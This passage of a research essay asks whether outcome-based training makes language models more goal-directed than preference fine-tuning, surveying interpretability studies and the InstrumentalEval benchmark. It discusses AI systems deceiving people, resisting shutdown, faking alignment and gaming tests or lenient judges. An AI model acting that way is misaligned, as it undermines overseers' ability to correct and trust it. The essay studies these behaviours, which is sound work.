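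They then ran DPO on software-generated pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not, that no person had judged. On prompts that tend to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The drop came from very small changes spread over many earlier units, which shifted the network's activity so that it matched the toxic units' stored patterns less often. The vectors that favoured toxic words had hardly changed, so the network could still produce toxic text, and a small edit brought the old behaviour back.

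DPO therefore taught the model to bypass something pretraining had built. A uniform shift in activity is enough to explain this, so the model need not have a state that represents politeness as a result to achieve. The finding also fits the training, because the model learned from stored texts and never had to work out an inoffensive reply itself. But this was one behaviour in one small model, and Lee and colleagues didn't look for a directive state or train the same model with a verifier.

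### Features before and after outcome-based training

Individual units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each pattern of activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as the start of a new paragraph. If researchers trained a separate dictionary for each stage of a model's training, feature 500 in one would have nothing to do with feature 500 in another. Du and colleagues solved this by training one dictionary on activity from all the stages together. The drift of a feature f is then simply

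Δ_f = (average activity of f after training) − (average activity of f before training)

They applied this to a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 13 points during GRPO training on mathematics. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest in the late layers. Features for arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical formulas, and breaks between steps became more active, while features for the people, objects and units in the problem became less active. *Sparse but Critical*, which studies the model's output instead of its features, likewise finds that outcome-based training makes sparse, targeted changes to next-token probabilities.

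These changes mostly affected how the model presented its answers. Du and colleagues gave each answer a strict score, which required the right answer inside the markers that training had rewarded, and a lenient score, which ignored the markers. Early training raised the strict score much more than the lenient one. The model could often already find the right answer but hadn't been putting it inside the markers.

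They then added the strengthened features directly to the untrained model's activity:

| | Strict score | Answers with the markers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Untrained model with features added | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| Trained model | 17.5% | 53.3% |

The added features reproduced the gain from training, which is good evidence that they caused it. The lenient score rose only modestly, so the gain was mainly in format. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 more steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. They also found a small set of features that the model needed for arithmetic. Removing these features greatly reduced its accuracy, but adding them to the untrained model recovered only a small part of the gain. Du and colleagues infer that reasoning depends on a computation that continues from step to step and can't be supplied as a fixed pattern.

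This method could easily miss a goal representation. The dictionary was trained on activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, but a state that guides the model's work might form only after it starts responding. Drift also measures how active a feature is, not how it affects the rest of the network.

### How an old state gets a new job

A simple example shows how a state can stay exactly as it was and still acquire a function. Suppose pretraining formed a state s because it helps to predict text about broken programs. It equals 1 when a test is failing and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the log-odds of the model opening the relevant file next are

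−2 + w·s

where w is the strength of the connection from the state to that action. If pretraining left w at 0.5, the model opens the file 18 per cent of the time when a test fails. If later training raises w to 3, it does so 73 per cent of the time. The state is active in the same situations as before, so its drift is zero, and only one weight has changed. But if w rose because opening the file led to working fixes, the state now has a job that pretraining never gave it.

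A fine-tuned model could therefore have new goals even if fine-tuning mostly reuses features learned in pretraining. Evidence of such reuse means that researchers can't determine whether the model has goals by looking for features that exist only after fine-tuning.

The features that Du and colleagues found illustrate this. Pretraining presumably formed the feature for step breaks because documents contain them. GRPO strengthened it while rewarding answers that the checking program could read. If that reward is why the feature became stronger, it now has the additional function of making answers readable to the program. This new function is modest and concerns only text, like producing R1-Zero's tags.

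However, training gives a state the function of finding right answers only if it strengthens that state because the answers it produced were correct. Du and colleagues cite work by Shao and others in which even spurious rewards improved accuracy by drawing out what a model had learned in pretraining. If the reward was unrelated to whether answers were correct, correctness can't explain why training strengthened the states that produced them. Those states would have become better at finding right answers without acquiring that function. Two models could therefore show the same improvement and the same change in features, while only one had gained a new function.

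### Moving the target

To show that a state is directive, researchers have to alter it while leaving the input unchanged, and see whether the system now works towards a different result by whatever route the circumstances require. This experiment tests Ward's criterion. The step-break features don't pass, because adding them to a model produced the same kind of formatting each time. The evidence would be stronger if adding them also made answers readable to a program that expected a completely different layout.

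Two studies of networks that play simple games come much closer. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), by Alex Turner and colleagues, examines a network that steers a mouse through a maze to some cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so the network seemed to have more than one goal, depending on the situation.

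The researchers found eleven channels that tracked where the cheese was. Each channel is a grid of activity corresponding to positions in the maze. When the researchers raised the activity at a different position, the mouse often headed there instead. Every maze has different walls, so the same kind of edit led to different sequences of moves, all towards the new target. The edits controlled the mouse only partially, and the network represented the cheese's location redundantly in several channels.

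This result may show only that the edit gave the network a false description of where the cheese was and left its goal alone, since the channels track the cheese. Similarly, a shopper who is told that the butter has moved will walk to a different aisle, but she still wants butter. In a person, we could distinguish a false belief from a changed goal by checking whether what she said or expected to see had also changed. The maze network uses the cheese's location for little besides moving toward it, so its state seems to be both descriptive and directive, like the hen's food call, and it still passes Ward's test.

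*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the level impossible. The network had no built-in planning procedure or model of the game. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one piece of information from a network's activity. For each square of the board, the probes could predict which way the player would next step onto it and which way a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions formed a plan for moves that were still far off, and the plan improved when the network had extra time to compute before moving.

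A probe might pick up information that the network never uses. So Bush and colleagues also wrote altered plans into the network's activity, such as plans to take a longer route, and the player tended to follow them. This shows that the plans guide the moves. The altered plans are also hard to interpret as false descriptions of the board, because the boxes and walls stayed where they were and only what the network was going to do changed. But the edits changed the route to the final result, boxes on the marked squares, and not the result itself, whereas the edits in the maze changed the destination.

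Both networks learned from scratch by reinforcement learning, without pretraining, so learning from reward must have produced these states and their functions. This is the clearest evidence that training on outcomes, with actions that have consequences over many steps, can create directive states. It is weaker evidence about language models, where such a state would have to compete with what pretraining has already provided. The search was also easier in the games, because a location in a maze corresponds to a position in a grid of activity, whereas nobody knows in advance what "the user's program works" should look like inside a language model.

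### Signals of value and correctness in language models

Language models represent some of the quantities that reinforcement learning uses. Demircan and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B simple tasks in which the prompt listed earlier choices and their rewards. They found features that closely matched the prediction error in DQN's learning rule, which is the difference between the reward a learner expected and what it then found. Altering these features disrupted the model's estimates of how good each choice was.

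The researchers attribute these signals, which are strikingly similar to an agent's, to training on next-token prediction. A model can better continue a record of someone's choices if it infers what that person has learned. The signals also describe the rewards listed in the prompt, which may be unrelated to the rewards used to train the model. So finding a value signal in a fine-tuned model isn't evidence that fine-tuning put it there, let alone that the model is pursuing what it measures.

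A model's estimate of whether its answer is correct is close to what verifiers reward. Anqi Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, 2025) trained probes on the internal activity of models that write long reasoning. The probes could predict fairly well whether an answer reached partway through the reasoning was correct. Using these predictions to stop the model early made it write less while remaining about as accurate. The model had evidently kept reasoning after its internal activity indicated that the answer was correct.

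Such an estimate would be very useful to a model whose goal was a correct answer, because the model could use it to decide when to check its work, start again or stop. The early-stopping result suggests that the models used it less than they could have, which resembles the gap between belief and action that Okcu and colleagues found in grid worlds. The estimate is the descriptive half of goal-directed control, but a probe that only reads information can't show whether a directive half uses it.

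A more direct test would adapt the maze experiment to a coding agent. Researchers could look for a state that differs between requests for a faster program and requests for a shorter one, then switch it partway through the task. If the state is directive, the agent should start making changes that serve the other request, vary those changes with the program, and treat different results as failures. If the switch only made words like "faster" more common in the agent's comments, the state would be a trigger for vocabulary. To compare the two kinds of training, researchers would have to run this test on models that started from the same weights and differed only in the source of the reward. The comparison of DPO with PRIME used one starting model, but it counted the weights that changed and didn't test for goals.

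### Goals in how a system divides up possibilities

All of these searches assume that a goal is a separate state that researchers could find and edit without changing the network's picture of the world. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) question that assumption in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. Standard reinforcement learning first describes the possible situations and then assigns rewards to them, but Amir and colleagues propose that the description depends on the goal. Someone who only wants to get to the park can treat all routes as the same. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass her favourite café become a separate group. The paper calls such groups "telic states", from the Greek word for an end or purpose. Formally, a goal is a preference ordering over distributions of experiences, and two distributions belong to the same telic state if the goal ranks them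 equally.

A coding model could have the goal of making tests pass without having an internal state that means "make the tests pass." Suppose its choices depend on whether a program passes the tests, but not on whether the program is an honest solution or a hack. The goal might show only in this pattern of choices. In that case, editing one state wouldn't change the goal, and failing to find a state that represents it wouldn't show that the model had no goal.

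Sorting programs into those that pass the tests and those that fail can't be the whole goal, because someone who wants the tests to fail would sort them the same way. Amir and colleagues avoid this problem by including a preference between the groups. But something in the network still has to favour one group, even if it is spread across many weights. Researchers could look for this preference by changing what a program must do to pass and checking whether the model still chooses programs that pass.

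A related philosophical argument concerns people who still divide up their options in a way that reflects values they no longer profess. For example, someone who has given up dieting and no longer believes in it might still sort every menu into light and heavy dishes before choosing. This sorting influences what she eats, but none of her present desires explains it. According to the argument, she is ambivalent because her old concern is still part of what she values. By contrast, if a designer had used a fixed reward to work out the best way for a machine to divide up its options, the division would reflect that reward and add nothing to it.

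The maze network learned its distinctions while learning to earn reward. A fine-tuned language model, by contrast, learned to distinguish honest work from dishonest work, or helping from flattering, during pretraining on human writing, before any rater or verifier scored it. Training on tests might then leave these distinctions unused without erasing them, much as DPO left the toxic units in place.

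But the argument is weaker for language models than for people. The dieter's categories are her own, and they affect what she orders. A pretrained model has to track the distinctions that dieters, cooks, inspectors and fraudsters each make, because it has to predict what each of them will write. It can't value everything they care about. A distinction counts as part of the model's goals only if it influences what the model does on its own tasks.

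## Comparing goal-directed behaviour in the trained models

Some means are useful for almost any goal. An agent can't fix bugs or cure diseases if it is switched off, for example, and money helps with both. Agents with very different goals may therefore seek many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. If outcome-based training makes models more goal-directed than preference fine-tuning does, it might also make them more willing to deceive people or resist shutdown when that would help them achieve their goals.

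*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) raised this question and introduced a benchmark for it, InstrumentalEval. Its 76 tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking computers, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned with people's wishes, and deception. In one task, an AI must report daily on a three-person project to a boss who may replace it if the work falls behind, and one of the three falls sick on the first day. Another language model scores each response from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows instrumental behaviour. The instrumental rate is the share of responses that score at least 0.5.

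Models trained in different ways usually also differ in size, pretraining data and instruction tuning. Any of these could explain a difference in how often the models pursue instrumental goals, so comparing finished models can't settle whether the training method caused it.

### One model at sixteen points in its training

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided many of these differences by following a single model through its training. They gave the 76 tasks to 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think: one from the end of the imitation stage, one from the end of DPO, and 14 from the outcome-based reinforcement learning that followed. GPT-4o scored the responses.

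| Point in training | Instrumental responses (of 76) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The rate rose by 13 points during DPO. It stayed near that level for several hundred steps of outcome-based training, apart from the peak at step 200, and then fell to less than half its starting value.

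The fall is better established than the rise. Between the imitation stage and the end of DPO, 18 tasks began to draw instrumental responses and eight stopped. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time. Between the imitation stage and the final model, three tasks began to draw such responses and 13 stopped, a split with a probability of about 2 per cent on the same assumption. The peak is the least certain. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88 per cent of the final model's responses, but on only 55 per cent of those from step 200. In a larger OLMo-3 model, the rate of instrumental responses also fell between the imitation stage and the end, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent, but Alparslan and colleagues didn't test that model after DPO.

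They also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. Outcome-based training often makes models reason for longer, as it did with R1-Zero, so the final model may have reached this limit more often before settling on a plan, which could explain some of the fall.

Even a reliable fall in the instrumental rate wouldn't show that the model's goals had weakened. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a check on a mathematics or coding problem gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or preserve itself. A model whose only goal was to solve one equation would gain nothing from money or from still running tomorrow. They also cite J. Dmitri Gallow's argument that agents with different goals may naturally choose different means. Outcome-based training could therefore make a model more single-minded about its tasks while lowering its instrumental rate.

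A high rate is equally ambiguous, because the tasks only require text about what an AI would do. A model with no goals of its own could score high by continuing a story about a scheming AI. Later training might also make such text less probable without removing the internal states that produce it, as DPO did with the toxic units in GPT-2. The benchmark therefore measures how readily a model writes about certain means, which is quite different from how strongly it pursues an end.

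### Using the abilities a model has

Success at tasks isn't a good measure either, because a weak model can do everything in its power and still fail. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

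where each result is an average over many attempts. A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1.

In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10 per cent. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is typically wrong by about 0.8 cm, and the average of nine readings by less than 0.3 cm. A model with the goal of building the tallest tower should therefore measure each block several times.

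Everitt and colleagues test how well a model can measure by giving it a separate task in which it only has to estimate one block's height. They then simulate the tower task by adding the model's typical errors to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seem tallest. The resulting towers show what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully during the tower task as it did in the separate one.

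Suppose two blocks chosen at random from a set of five make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 17.3 cm, but its towers average 16.8 cm, its score is (16.8 − 15)/(17.3 − 15) ≈ 0.78. A model that measures less accurately, and could average only 16.8 cm, would score 1 for equally tall towers.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. Most of them fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got a reading of 11.3 cm, taller than any of the blocks could be. It wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, then built without doing so. Telling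 a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

These scores don't show whether models trained mainly on outcomes are more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues tried models that reason at length before answering, which usually get a lot of outcome-based training. They couldn't evaluate these models systematically because the models often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of their training from that of their size or data.

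Training on long episodes could still raise the score, because measuring a block again is a purely instrumental step, like reading a file before fixing a bug. A model rewarded for the height of its finished towers would learn to measure more if doing so led to taller towers.

A model can also score low because it is pursuing goals besides the one in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues assess only how far a model pursues the prompt's goal, and they acknowledge that fine-tuning may have given it others, such as keeping its responses short or finishing quickly. A model that stopped measuring to keep its response short would be pursuing two goals and giving up some of one for the other.

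### Plans in games and in code

Interpretationist philosophers hold that a system has desires if attributing desires to it best explains what it does, so they would take such behaviour as evidence about a model's mind. Goldstein and Levinstein apply this standard to experiments in which ChatGPT played economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer if it had previously been the responder, while the GPT-4 version asked for less as responder if it had previously been the proposer.

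Goldstein and Levinstein find this suggestive but not decisive evidence of the rich plans that beliefs and desires require. It seems weak evidence of a plan. A model might raise its offer because it expects a low one to fail, or because the earlier round is still part of its input and shifts the probabilities of its words. Experimenters could distinguish these explanations by changing what the second player is likely to accept and checking whether the offers change accordingly.

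The 2026 version of their paper adds coding agents, which provide better evidence because they divide a job into parts, run tests and change their approach when a plan fails. It also lists reasons for doubt. One is that users set the agents' goals, but this matters little if a requested bug fix can be a model's goal. Another is that an agent usually starts each session without memory of earlier ones, which limits how long its goals can last but doesn't rule out short-lived goals.

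Goldstein and Levinstein worry more about instability. A small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means. They suggest two replies. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own desires, so that an agent playing chess wants to win but doesn't care about a poem being written in another session. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different behaviour. The first reply would suit a model trained on thousands of separate tasks, and the second would suit a model trained on approval. But "pleasing the user" is compatible with almost any response, so it explains little unless it also predicts which responses the model will avoid.

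### Unity of purpose

Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that having goals and ways of reaching them isn't enough for agency. Shea's *Representation and Agency*, a short summary of the argument, gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also wants his friends to respect him. If he gives more weight to food at one moment and to respect the next, one action may undo what he gained by another. An agent therefore needs a mechanism for weighing its goals against each other in a fairly stable way.

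Interpretationists attribute goals only where behaviour forms a coherent pattern, so their account already includes this requirement. Realists take goals to be real internal states, so they have to add the requirement separately. Suppose a coding agent has one state that directs it towards faster programs and another that directs it towards simpler ones. It stores some results to save time, deletes them because they complicate the program, and then stores them again. Both states could pass every test for being a directive representation, yet the agent would achieve neither speed nor simplicity. Shea therefore treats mechanisms for coherence as another respect in which a system can be more or less of an agent, and he thinks the need for them grows as the system's ways of choosing actions become more complex. These mechanisms can come from a system's design or its training.

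Outcome-based training over long episodes encourages coherence within a task. An agent that keeps storing and deleting the same results will often run out of turns and fail, and training will weaken whatever caused the repetition. But GRPO compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same task, so no comparison depends on whether solving an equation matters more than fixing a program, or whether either matters more than being honest about the result. Even within a task, the model learns to balance speed against simplicity only if the check measures both.

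Preference fine-tuning constantly involves such trade-offs. When one reply is kinder and another more accurate, the rater has to choose, and the choice reflects how much the rater values kindness relative to accuracy. The reward model then imposes an order on these choices by giving each reply a single score. Suppose three raters rank three replies from best to worst as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. By two votes to one, they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so their group preferences form a cycle. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the Bradley–Terry formula fits the votes best when all three scores are equal.

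The same reward model also scores replies on every subject, so similar trade-offs recur in very different conversations. The language model could therefore learn one general way of making them, which might look like a stable character. But the reward model's coherence may not carry over to the language model, which could instead earn high scores through many separate habits that conflict in situations the training never covered.

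Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, provide some evidence about how widely learned preferences spread. They trained three pretrained models on survey questions, each paired with the majority answer of one of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and they mixed the two groups' answers in 11 proportions. Every model was first trained by imitation. Some then went through DPO, some through GRPO, and some through both, in either order. The models came to favour the better-represented group even on questions that the training hadn't covered. On questions it had covered, all the training sequences exaggerated the imbalance in the data, and the two that ended with GRPO exaggerated it least.

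Preferences were also harder to change in models that had shown them since the first stage of training. Liu and colleagues used an intervention called Override to try to change Llama models' answers without altering their weights. Among models with two stages of training, the flip rate was 2 per cent for those that leaned Republican after both stages and 10 per cent for those that were neutral after the first and leaned Republican after the second. After three stages, the corresponding rates were 1 and 15 per cent.

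This unity is limited. People's political opinions on different subjects tend to go together, and a pretrained model has been trained on a great deal of their writing, so it may extend a familiar type of person to new questions, and could do so without weighing anything. The GRPO models in these experiments were also trained on survey opinions rather than task success, so the results compare training algorithms while the source of the reward stays much the same.

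They suggest that the first stage, imitation, contributes a good deal to whatever stability there is. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) also supports this. It tracks what happened to habits that Tülu 3 models had acquired from their imitation data during DPO and then during training with verifiers. Some habits became stronger and others weaker, with no clear pattern, but in general they didn't disappear. So if a model has a stable character, preference fine-tuning may have adjusted it without creating it. Preference fine-tuning still seems better suited than separate verifiable tasks to making a model's priorities consistent across subjects, while long episodes with a definite result seem better suited to keeping the model from undermining itself within a single episode.

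### Whether there is anything to measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. It gives the example of a mouse that seems to be looking for cheese in a maze. A behavioural measure from MacDermott and colleagues rates the mouse as more goal-directed the better its moves fit the assumption that it is trying to reach the cheese. But the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now, or just something to stop its hunger. Adding a detail always gives a slightly different goal, and the same moves may fit all of them.

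The calculation becomes harder still if there are two mice. Each mouse's best move then depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. Methods for solving such problems quickly become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a chosen model fits the system, not a property the system has by itself.

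They don't think researchers can avoid this problem by examining a system's internal states. Two systems might pursue the same goal through different internal states. A goal can also depend on something outside the system. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese but represent only something yellow. To support this view, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance.

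That experiment shows less than they claim. Networks with different weights can compute the same thing, so it isn't surprising that the weights lacked a common code. Researchers who look for goals usually examine a network's activity on particular inputs, or change that activity and see what happens. The networks in the experiment were also classifiers, which have no goals on Butlin's account.

A realist can accept that different systems pursue a goal in different ways, just as mercury and electronic thermometers work differently but both measure temperature. Ward's criterion likewise concerns what a state can bring about, whatever it is made of. The point about the yellow cheese is also compatible with the historical account, which already relies on facts outside the system.

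It is harder to determine which cheese the mouse wants, but experiments can narrow it down. Someone can swap the piece of cheese for another, make the mouse wait to eat it, or offer a different food. How the mouse would respond doesn't depend on who is watching. Some vagueness will remain, as it does for the frog and the fly, but that doesn't make what the mouse wants a matter of interpretation, just as a hill doesn't become a matter of interpretation because its edge is vague.

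Everitt and colleagues provide some evidence for the realist. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which ranged from measuring blocks to building two equal towers despite random errors and distracting text. They also ranked in a broadly similar order on how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This is what one would expect if goal-directedness were a fairly stable property of a model, although every task involved blocks.

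Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a goal-directedness score means nothing until someone specifies the goal, though they accept that such measures can be useful tools. They propose watching how agents behave over time in realistic simulations, without assuming that the agents have goals. The lack of an absolute scale matters less when comparing two training methods, because researchers can give the same task to two models that began with identical weights and record which one keeps reaching the result when something gets in the way.

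### Separating the source of reward from its reach

Such a comparison would need four training runs, so that both the judge and the automatic check are used with single responses and with many turns. All four would start from the same instruction-tuned model, use GRPO with the same settings, and train on the same faulty programs. In the single-response runs, the model would be given the program and write a repair. In the multi-turn runs, it could also open files, run the program and revise its work. The judge would assess the written repair or, in the multi-turn runs, the record of the whole episode. The automatic check would run tests on the final program.

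The usual comparison is between a chatbot trained on ratings of its replies and an agent trained on test results, which changes both factors at once. Suppose an experimenter gave the four trained models new tasks with the most obvious route blocked, and they reached the requested result in the following shares of tasks, which are invented figures.

| | One response | Many turns |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 30% | 52% |
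| Automatic check | 34% | 60% |

Across all four figures, moving to many turns adds an average of (22 + 26)/2 = 24 points, and replacing the judge with the automatic check adds an average of (4 + 8)/2 = 6 points. The usual comparison would use only the 30 and 60 per cent figures, and might credit the whole difference to the check. The check adds 8 points in long episodes and 4 in short ones. Real results could reverse this pattern.

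Judges and tests make different numbers of mistakes, so an apparent effect of the feedback source might only be an effect of its accuracy. If the judge approved 90 per cent of working programs and 20 per cent of broken ones, the researchers could randomly change some of the tests' verdicts until the tests had the same error rates. This wouldn't remove every difference, because a judge's mistakes aren't random. The judge may consistently favour confident comments, for example, and a model can learn to exploit that. It would therefore be worth running the experiment with both the matched error rates and the original verdicts.

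Long episodes also contain more text, so the runs can't match in both number of episodes and number of tokens. The models trained on single responses would also be at a disadvantage in any test that required tools. Briefly training the model to imitate tool use, before the four runs separated, would give all of them the basic skill.

The researchers would need to measure more than success rates. They could adjust for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, and use tasks outside programming to see whether any difference carried over. Including a test that the user has said is faulty would help show whether a model was aiming at a working program, a passed check or approval. Conflicting requests, such as for speed and simplicity, would show whether it balanced them consistently. Since OLMo-3's instrumental rate rose before it fell, the researchers should also test each model at several points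 in training. They could also follow Liu and colleagues in using three different pretrained models, because a result from one might depend on its pretraining.

A fifth model could be trained only to imitate the successful episodes of the agent trained with tools and tests. Like the network that copied DQN's moves, it wouldn't be an agent on Butlin's account. If it failed whenever a new obstacle appeared, learning from results would have made a visible difference. If it coped as well as the original agent, these behavioural tests couldn't detect the difference in training history that his account depends on.
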